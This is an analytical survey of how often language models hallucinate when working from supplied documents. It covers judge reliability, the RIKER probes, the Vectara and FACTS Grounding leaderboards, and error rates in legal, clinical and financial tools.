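*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 660 summaries from ten models and kept mainly those on which existing detectors disagreed. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and most were close to 50%, which is chance level. The researchers chose the summaries for being hard and used some of the same detectors to choose them, so the results don't show that judges are no better than chance in ordinary use.

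*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives a fairer picture. It tested judges on FaithBench and three other human-labelled sets. The best combination of model and prompt averaged 77%. HHEM, which Vectara uses for its widely cited hallucination leaderboard, averaged 66% when it read whole summaries.

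The same researchers got much better results on FaithBench by showing the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with their human annotations. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84%, compared with at most 69% for any judge without the examples. With debatable cases excluded, o3-mini flagged 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and 27 of 203 consistent ones, a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. On material this hard, it would report a hallucination rate of 13% for a model that made no errors. Majority votes among three or four models scored 80% to 81%, below o3-mini alone. The method works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated.

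Judges with similar balanced accuracy can still flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared five judges from 2024 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labelled datasets, which they divided into 14. GPT-4 Turbo's balanced accuracy averaged 76%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck classifier averaged 77%. On 5 of the 14 datasets, however, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of these two judges were flagged by both. A developer looking for patterns in a chatbot's errors could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the judge.

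The judges' estimated error rates also differed, even on a set of dialogue summaries where all five had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one model's claim-level error rate by 13 points, while two smaller classifiers overestimated the rates. For whole summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's largest error grew to 30 points, because missing a single unfaithful claim can be enough for it to count a bad summary as faithful.

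All five judges also relied heavily on whether a claim's words matched the source. In summaries and long answers, they missed about half of the unsupported claims whose wording closely followed the source, and they were more likely to reject supported claims that used different wording. A model that paraphrases more can therefore look less faithful than one that copies.

Shen's results depended even more on which model was being judged. His embedding-based score was meant to be higher for faithful answers. It was slightly higher for the three Llama-2 models, but for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, the hallucinated answers scored higher on average. The method is much simpler than a modern judge, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a detector tested on one model's answers will work on another's.

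The judges in these tests on natural errors date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably do better, but their error rates still need to be measured on the answers they are meant to judge.

### How much people disagree

All these scores depend on the human labels being correct. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked this on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They used four large models to look for labels that might be wrong, and kept 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the label and the model's explanation passed three automatic checks. People then reviewed each case and found that the label was wrong in 117, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly wrong in only 68.

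That makes about 7% of all the examples mislabelled and 9% ambiguous. The true shares could be higher, because the search could not find wrong labels that matched all four models' judgements. In one ambiguous example, the answer depends on whether the reader knows that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. The reviewers initially agreed with each other on only 52% of these difficult cases.

Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous examples raised OpenAI's o1 from 73 to 85 on macro F1, an accuracy measure, while MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine judges. Part of the general rise in scores was inevitable, because the clean-up removed or relabelled examples on which models had disagreed with the labels. The change in ranking is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that differences of a few points between judges on older benchmarks mean little.

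Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the kind of error. Bao and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 for telling clear hallucinations from clean summaries, but 0.58 when annotators also had to pick out "questionable" cases. Both figures reflect agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, although most of them were specialists.

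Human errors also affect the corrected rates. Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a judge flags exactly those 80, and annotators notice only 40 of them. Measured against the annotators' labels, the judge appears to have made 40 false alarms, so the formula lowers its accurate estimate of 8% to 4%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to undo this if the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. That independence is doubtful, since both can easily miss the same subtle error.

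### When to use a judge and when to use fixed rules

The main argument for automatic judges is scale. Seo and colleagues' reviewers needed about four minutes per example, so one person would need almost 670 hours for 10,000 similar answers. A judge also applies the same rubric to every answer, and other researchers can rerun it while the same model version is available.

An automatic judge can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other on one narrow question, but noticeably less often on another, even with the same dialogues. When Cho and colleagues checked the quality of their dialogues, their judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether an answer was correct, and the annotators agreed with each other 96% of the time. On whether a planted error was of the intended type, the judge agreed with the annotators 77% of the time, while the annotators agreed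 with each other 85% of the time.

The alternative is to write questions that a fixed rule can score. Hildebrand and colleagues did this with their lists of required phrases, plus a small embedding model to recognise abstentions. Independent raters scored how well the resulting labels agreed with their own view, giving 4.6 out of 5 for correctness and 4.5 for hallucination. Scores from a fixed rule are the same on every run, and anyone who doubts them can check the phrase list.

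Fixed rules also misgrade answers. If the required phrase is "30 days", an answer of "30 days, or 60 if you kept the receipt" passes despite the invented exception, while "thirty days" fails unless someone has listed it as an alternative. Rules work best for short answers known in advance, such as a date or a fee, and for probe questions, where the only task is to detect an abstention. They can't score a free-form summary, so evaluators need either people or a judge whose error rates have been measured on similar summaries.

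## How often do models invent answers about documents they have been given?

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on questions about sets of business documents. It scored the answers with fixed rules, which take so little effort to run that one study can cover dozens of models. Some of the questions were probes about people or contract terms that the documents never mentioned. With 32,000 tokens of documents (32K), the best model invented an answer to 1.19% of these probe questions, and the median model to about 25%.

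Roig did not test closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. Most figures for closed models come from tests of summaries and long answers, which count other kinds of failure and rank the models differently.

### How Roig builds the documents

Roig (2025) had introduced the method, RIKER, in a smaller study, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. Roig starts from the answers, whereas test makers usually start from existing documents and pay people to find the right answers in them. Software fills a database with invented facts, such as who rents which property from whom, at what rent and with which optional clauses. It then turns the facts into documents by filling in templates, without using a language model, and varies the tone, the order of the sections and the standard wording.

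The documents are leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. They share one pool of names, so an agent who closes a lease can also write a field report and be the subject of an evaluation. In the 2025 study, the 32K set contained 110 documents and the 200K set contained 637. Some questions need only one document ("What is the monthly rent?"), while others, such as how many leases a particular landlord has, need many. The software can calculate every answer from the database.

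One kind of probe question asks about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents. The name is an unused one from the same pool, so it resembles the names that do appear. The other kind asks about an optional item that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only correct replies are "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent. Each question specifies the form of the answer, and a program compares the reply with the database.

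Fabrication rates measured with few probe questions can be unreliable. The 2025 study had 110 questions at 32K, and only about a tenth of them were probes. Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated on 40.9% of the probes. In the 2026 study, which used many more questions, its rate at the same length was 7.04%. Roig had already suspected that the small sample explained the first figure. Even with 150 probes, the measured rate can vary, and the larger Qwen3 235B ranged from 11.2% to 18.5% across four sets of that size.

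### Fabrication at 32K, 128K and 200K tokens

Around Christmas 2025, Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures for the 2026 study. All 35 models answered questions about 32K tokens of documents, 26 also did so at 128K, and 11 at 200K. The table gives the fabrication rate on probe questions for some of these models. Each figure is the model's lowest rate across all the temperatures and hardware tested, so an operator who doesn't know the best settings should expect a somewhat higher rate.

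| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.37% | 12.43% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 5.06% | 9.72% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | not tested |
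| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |

With contexts of 32K tokens, seven of the 35 models had fabrication rates below 10%, most of them between 5% and 7%, while more than half had rates above 25%. At 128K, five of 26 models stayed below 10%, and at 200K, none of the 11 did. The 200K result is weaker than it seems because five of the seven best models at 32K do not support contexts that long and could not be tested.

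Comparing the same 11 models at every length shows the effect of length more fairly. Their median fabrication rate was about the same at 32K (23%) and 128K (22%), but rose to 41% at 200K.

GLM 4.6 is the extreme case, fabricating on about 7% of probes at 32K and about 70% at 200K. Its accuracy on all questions fell from 93% to 38%. The high fabrication rate at 200K was probably not a fluke, since it was 78.6% in the 2025 study. Its successor, GLM 4.7, fabricated less at 128K than at 32K, but its rate jumped to 47% beyond 128K, so an operator who stopped testing at 128K would have missed the increase.

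Seven of the 26 models fabricated less at 128K than at 32K. The largest falls were in small models, such as Llama 3.2 1B (47% to 28%), Granite 4.0 H Small (43% to 34%) and Llama 3.1 8B (40% to 32%). Overall accuracy also fell from 54% to 44% for both Granite 4.0 H Small and Llama 3.1 8B. These two models may have found less in the longer documents and replied "Unknown" more often, which is correct for a probe but wrong for most other questions. Llama 3.2 1B got fewer than 30% of all questions right at either length, so its improvement on probes means little.

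Longer sets also contain more documents and more similar names, so these results cannot show whether length itself causes the extra fabrication. Separating these factors requires controlled experiments.

### Finding facts and recognising that they are missing

A model can be good at finding facts in a document and still invent facts that are absent. Roig uses "grounding" to mean accuracy on single-document questions, which measures only whether the model found the right fact and read it correctly. At a context length of 32K tokens, Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, scored 90% on grounding and GLM 4.5 Air scored 91%. But Llama fabricated answers to about 50% of the questions that the documents didn't answer, compared with about 3% for GLM 4.5 Air. The two models would have looked nearly equal on a test with only answerable questions.

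Roig infers that developers train resistance to fabrication separately, and that a model's family predicts it better than its size. The first idea is plausible, but the study did not examine how the models were trained. The evidence for the second is mixed. Size is a poor guide, since the Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters fabricated more than the one with 8 billion. But a good result for one version of a family does not guarantee a good result for the next. At 32K, the fabrication rate rose with each full-size GLM version, from 1.19% for GLM 4.5 to 7.04% for GLM 4.6 and 16.27% for GLM 4.7.

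### Temperature

Operators who want reliable answers often set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Roig compared this setting with temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations, but one of the higher settings gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%. Roig concludes from this that a temperature of 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

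That conclusion is too strong, because the count compares temperature 0 with the best of three others. If temperature had no effect, 0 would come first in about a quarter of the combinations, but it came first in 47%. An operator who has to choose a setting without testing would do reasonably well with 0. The differences are usually small. At 32K, the typical gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points. Gaps of that size can arise by chance, since two servers with the same hardware, both running Qwen3 235B at temperature 0, gave fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6%.

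Temperature had a clearer effect on repetition, which is a separate problem from fabrication. With long documents, some models began repeating themselves and continued until they reached the maximum length. At 128K, this happened in 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at a temperature of 0 and 2% at 1.0. For GLM 4.7 at 200K, the figures were 2.6% and 0.05%. Once repetition becomes the most probable continuation, a model at temperature 0 cannot leave the loop, while some randomness can break it.

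### What a probe rate means in ordinary use

If 5% of users' questions have no answer in the documents, the median model, which invented answers to 25% of such questions in testing, would invent answers to 1.25% of all questions. GLM 4.5 with a 32K context would invent answers to about 0.06%.

Mistakes on the other 95% of questions, which the documents do answer, would then be more common than fabrications. At its best, GLM 4.5 got 2.3% of single-document questions wrong. At that rate, mistakes on answerable questions would affect 2.2% of all questions, more than 30 times the share that would get fabricated answers. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 70B gives mistakes on 9.3% of all questions and fabrications on 2.5%. The two would be equally common for Llama only if about 17% of users' questions had no answer in the documents.

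Those wrong answers include false refusals, which are not hallucinations in the usual sense. They also come from the easier questions. Accuracy fell most with length on questions that require counting or adding across documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of these correctly at 32K and 61% at 200K.

Any of these figures could be higher or lower on real documents. Templated documents state each fact clearly, while a real contract may contradict itself or put an exception in an appendix. Real users may also ask about things the documents almost cover, and a model might find it harder to abstain on those questions than on one about the lease of someone the documents never mention. Roig describes success at extracting facts from RIKER's documents as necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones.

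Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an enterprise AI company, and the research firm Signal65 provided most of the hardware. The fixed scoring rules leave less room for bias than a judge would, but according to the 2026 paper, nobody has replicated its findings with a different method.

### Newer models and closed models

The developers of several of these models have since released new versions. *HALC-Bench*, a smaller test by Dilmegani last updated in August 2026, includes some of these versions alongside closed models. It uses 204 questions about figures that do not exist in the target document, with long texts placed at the beginning, middle and end of the model's context window. Accuracy measures how well a model avoids inventing evidence for the missing figure.

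| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (as an agent) | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 94.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 92.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% |

The top three models on this list are closed, but so is the one at the bottom. Anthropic's two Claude models are 18.6 points apart, but Fable 5 ran as an agent, which may explain part of the gap. The sample is also small, so a model with a true error rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 204 questions. These figures suggest that the best models of mid-2026 rarely invent an answer on such probes, even in long contexts. They don't show that the newer open models improved on the ones Roig tested, because the documents and questions were different.

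### Summaries: the Vectara leaderboard

Even when a model is asked to summarise a document, with no question to answer, it can add unsupported details or change what the document says. Vectara has tracked these errors since 2023 on a public leaderboard, which it rebuilt in late 2025 because the top models' scores had become too close to tell apart.

The new version uses more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000 in the old one. They come from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport, and some are as long as 32K tokens. About half are complex. One, for example, is an extract from a technical manual that explains which pins on a chip control how it starts up. The model has to summarise each article in no more than a fifth of its length, using only the information in it and making no inferences. It may decline with a set sentence if the text is unreadable or insufficient.

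The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that Vectara's HHEM classifier scores below its usual threshold of 0.5. Refusals don't count towards the rate, but Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised. Its list of the top 25 models included only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

Rates were much higher on the new articles than on the old ones, and they rose with the articles' length and complexity. At launch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, followed closely by models from the Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2 and Granite 4 families. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 all exceeded 10%. Comparing a model's rate on the old leaderboard with its rate on the new one makes it look as if the model got worse, when only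 the articles changed.

Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, beat several of the most capable ones. Models trained to reason at length may draw more conclusions of their own, which the instructions forbid. HHEM may also score some writing styles more harshly than others. It flagged only 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so at most 3.3% of them were false alarms, but the rate of false alarms could be higher for a model that paraphrases more freely.

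Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked on the leaderboard, tested HHEM and found that it was often wrong about whole summaries. The leaderboard now uses a commercial version, and the launch announcement doesn't give its sensitivity or specificity. Vectara also sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, so it benefits when the problem looks serious.

### Long answers: FACTS Grounding

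FACTS Grounding tests how models respond to requests for detailed answers about a document they are given. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to 32K tokens and an instruction to use only that document. People wrote the requests, avoiding tasks that called for creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge. About three in ten requests require the model to find facts, and a similar share require it to find and summarise material. For example, one request was for the outcomes across three kinds of complication, using a study of pregnancies in women over 40.

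An answer passes only if it meets the request and is fully attributable to the document. Even a long answer fails if it contains one unsupported claim, and a reply that avoids the question also fails. The failure rate is therefore a share of answers, not of claims, and it will be higher than the share of answers with a hallucination because some answers fail only for being unhelpful.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports these results for a second version of the test, which uses the same examples with new judge models.

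| Model | Answers that passed | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ±2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | ±2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ±2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | ±3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | ±2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1% | ±2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8% | ±2.4 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | ±2.3 |
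| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | ±2.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% | ±2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% | ±2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | ±3.0 |

Some newer models did worse on FACTS Grounding than their predecessors. GPT-5.1 passed far less often than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that recalled more facts also didn't always use documents better. On the same researchers' test of recall without documents, o3 answered 57% of questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 31%, but Flash passed FACTS Grounding almost twice as often as o3.

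The margins cover only chance variation, and the choice of judges can matter much more. The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists a score of 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the same examples, so its failure rate rose from about 12% to 26%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 85.3% to 69.9%. Small differences between the versions of each model may have contributed, but the judges probably explain most of the change.

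Google built the test, and its models hold three of the top four places. Google DeepMind chose the original judges from three companies so that the other judges would offset any one judge's bias towards its own model family. This reduces the risk of biased judging, but Google still chose the examples.

### Why the rankings differ

The three main tests share a broad subject, but they measure different failures.

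| | RIKER probes | Vectara | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Generated business documents, 32K to 200K tokens | Articles up to 32K tokens | Documents from the web, up to 32K tokens |
| Task | Answer a question about something absent | Summarise | Write a long answer to a request |
| Failure | Any specific answer | A summary that HHEM scores below 0.5 | Any unsupported claim, or an answer that doesn't meet the request |
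| A refusal | Correct | Left out of the rate | A failure |
| Scoring | Fixed rules | One classifier | Several large models |

At least one of IBM's Granite 4 models was close to the top of Vectara's leaderboard, but the three that Roig tested fabricated on between 43% and 78% of probes at 32K. These results are compatible, because a model can summarise an article faithfully and still invent a rent when someone asks about a lease that doesn't exist.

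GPT-5 was among the best models on Google's FACTS Grounding, where it failed 30% of the time. Its hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard was lower than that, but too high for the top group. The FACTS rate may be higher partly because answers to detailed requests contain more claims than short summaries do. FACTS also fails incomplete answers, whereas Vectara's classifier doesn't check for omissions, so a cautious model that writes little has an advantage on Vectara's test and a disadvantage on FACTS.

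## How often do tools for law, medicine and finance misstate their sources?

Errors are common enough in all three fields that a professional has to check the output. In 2024, three commercial legal research tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 17% to 33% of test questions. Physicians at a Californian health system found invented content in 11.5% of the consultation notes they reviewed. Three leading models of 2025 got 4% to 11% of figures from company reports wrong. These rates don't show which field has the worst tools, because the first is per answer, the second per note and the third per figure.

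### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products sold to US lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each one searches a legal database and writes an answer from what it finds. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the tests, so they could not pick questions afterwards that made the tools look bad. There were 80 general research questions, 70 on points where courts disagree or the law has changed, 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 based on a false premise.

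The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so an answer that faithfully repeated an overruled case would count as one. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader, who had only the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on 85% of 48 sampled answers.

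| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often per question, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinations. It searches only guidance written by Thomson Reuters' editors, not court decisions. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But the two Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

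Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If a 219-word answer has a 17% chance of containing an error and errors are independent, a 350-word answer would have about a 26% chance. Length therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between the two tools.

Both companies had advertised much better results. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that searching the database first cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". After the tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and explained that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". By this definition, a citation is hallucination-free if its link leads to a real document, even if the answer citing it is false. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable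 opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI gave a false answer with a link to a real case by a different judge.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but its tests took place between March and May 2024, so the rates describe early versions of these products.

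### Questions about the GDPR and a civil code

Das and colleagues studied eight systems built by researchers rather than commercial products. Their August 2026 paper analyses answers to 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. Each system pairs one of four models with one of two search methods, either BM25, which matches words, or E5, which compares embeddings.

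In the table, the first two rates for each law count unsupported and contradicted claims. The third is meant to count only contradictions.

| System | GDPR: claims | GDPR: answers | GDPR: answers, contradictions only | Civil code: claims | Civil code: answers | Civil code: answers, contradictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 45.8% | 24.4% |
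| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 16.4% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 14.7% | 4.1% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 32.1% | 27.9% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 11.4% | 3.3% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 22.0% | 20.8% |

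Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest claim-level rates, at 9.5% for the GDPR and 17.9% for the civil code. These rates are averages over answers. If all the claims are pooled instead, the civil code rate falls to about 15%, based on the paper's counts of bad claims per answer.

An answer with more claims has more chances to contain an error. On questions about the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 retrieval got only 1.5% of claims wrong, but it averaged 18 claims per answer, and a fifth of its answers contained an error. Mixtral with E5 retrieval got 4.7% of claims wrong but averaged only six per answer, so almost the same share of its answers contained an error. Most answers with errors had only one wrong claim, and the highest number in any answer was nine.

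The contradiction rates are not a reliable guide to how many of the errors are serious, because some are inconsistent with the broader rates. Every contradicted claim should also count towards the broader rate, so the contradiction rate should never be higher, but for answers it is higher in 5 of the 16 cases. With BM25 and GPT-5 on the civil code, for example, it is twice the broader rate. The two rates may compare the claims with different references, such as the retrieved passages for one and the correct answer for the other, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

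A legal expert also wrote 142 new questions, half about each law, and six of the systems answered them. The share of answers with a bad claim ranged from 4.2% to 42.3% on the GDPR and from 8.5% to 40.8% on the civil code. Das and colleagues conclude that their findings hold beyond the original questions. Llama did still do worst overall, but the findings did not hold for every system. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest rate on the original civil code questions, at 8.3%, but its rate on the new ones was 33.8%, the same as for E5 with Llama.

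The results for different kinds of question are just as mixed. One false-premise question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. All six systems did worst on false-premise questions when the expert's questions covered the GDPR, with rates of up to 54%, but only two of the six did when they covered the civil code. The commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on false-premise questions, although a tool could earn credit on these just by reporting that it had found no relevant sources.

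Das and colleagues also report that questions typical of legal experts generally lead to fewer hallucinations than those typical of officials or ordinary citizens. For BM25 with Llama on the civil code, the hallucination rates were 26% for experts' questions, 72% for officials' and 80% for citizens'. With GPT-5 instead of Llama, the order reversed, with rates of 12% for experts' questions, 3.5% for officials' and 2.9% for citizens'.

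The researchers list expert review of the hallucination labels as future work. Claim-level rates of 1% or 2% are so low that labelling errors could account for much of them.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

The best-known legal hallucinations are citations of cases that do not exist. In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions over a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Magesh and colleagues point to many similar incidents since then, and Das and colleagues cite a tracker of court sanctions published by GC AI. Such lists include only the filings in which somebody noticed a problem, and they do not give a rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. A thousand known incidents would be 1% of 100,000 such filings but only 0.01% of ten million. The count also rises when more lawyers use AI or when judges check citations more carefully, even if the models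 are improving. Measuring the rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of AI-assisted filings.

### Clinical notes

AI scribes record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested the drafting step. They ran 18 versions of a note-writing system on 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, producing 450 notes. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

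Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Major hallucinations were most common in the treatment plan. Of all the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations. The rest took something out of context or invented a causal link.

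The 1.47% rate is per sentence, and the notes averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently, about 35% of notes would contain at least one, and the true share can't be higher than 42%. There was roughly one major hallucination for every five notes.

Omissions were more common. The doctors judged that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) contained relevant information missing from the note, and rated 286 of these omissions as major. That is almost four omissions per note, and two major ones for every three notes. The percentage is low mainly because the total includes everything said, such as greetings and repetition.

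These totals combine good and bad versions of the system, so 1.47% isn't the error rate of any particular product. In one version, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. That version produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. A version with a more detailed prompt produced only one major hallucination in its 25 notes, but it had 10 major omissions.

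Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The AI notes had fewer errors and about as many omissions, though the studies probably counted these differently. Most of the researchers worked at Tortus AI, a London company that sells an AI scribe, when they posted the preprint in 2024.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for researchers, reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches the rate per sentence in the Tortus study. The rate would be many times higher if the same errors were counted per note, so the range partly reflects the choice of unit.

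*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI scribe used with real patients at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, thirty-one physicians used it for 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of the drafts.

| Problem in the draft | Share of 356 notes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | No mention of a scan that the physician had discussed |
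| Hallucination (never discussed) | 11.5% | A history of osteoporosis that nothing supported |
| Wrong inclusion (discussed, but misattributed or irrelevant) | 9.3% | The spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's |
| Bias | 1.1% | |

The physician judged that 5.3% of the notes contained an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. Examples include a statement in one draft that the patient had diabetes and an instruction in another to start taking aspirin for ankle pain.

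The hallucination rate per note is well below the 35% or so estimated for the Tortus notes. The scribe may have been better, but the studies also used different methods. The physicians in California reviewed their own notes from memory, without a transcript, typically about four hours after the visit. They had also volunteered to try the scribe. Both factors could have lowered the number of errors they reported.

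All these errors were in drafts, which physicians could correct before signing. The study didn't measure how many errors reached the patient's record, but physicians left 15% of notes completely unedited in a sample of 960 for which the vendor could supply data. *From authoring to editing*, published in October 2026, argues that across research on scribes, most error rates come from validation studies rather than real use, and that the published evidence doesn't show whether clinicians catch the errors.

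Other evidence from clinics is harder to turn into a rate. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a 2026 evaluation of an outpatient trial, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including medications, allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. Of those staff, 20% saw them frequently. These are shares of staff, so a clinician who saw one bad note in a hundred counts the same towards the 47% as one who saw twenty. By contrast, in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians in one medical group checked a random selection of their own notes and found hallucinations and omissions infrequent.

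*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch, the patient watchdog in England, found scribes making these errors. Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and the regulator had classed none as a medical device. Reports like this show that the errors reach real records, but they don't measure how often.

### Company filings

Financial questions make it easier to distinguish a wrong number from an invented one. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured wrong numbers. They hid 2,406 figures, one at a time, in the text of annual reports by 453 large US companies, and asked models to work out each figure from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. Every figure could be worked out from this material, so the models never needed to abstain. A program compared each answer's number and unit with the original, allowing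 for differences in rounding and format.

Claude Sonnet 4 got 4.4% of the figures wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.1% and GPT-4.1 10.8%, while the open model Llama 3.3 70B got 63% wrong. But the program also marked correct numbers wrong when the unit was missing, such as "5.2 million" for "$5.2 million". If only the number counts, Gemini's error rate falls to 2.2%, below Claude's 4.2%.

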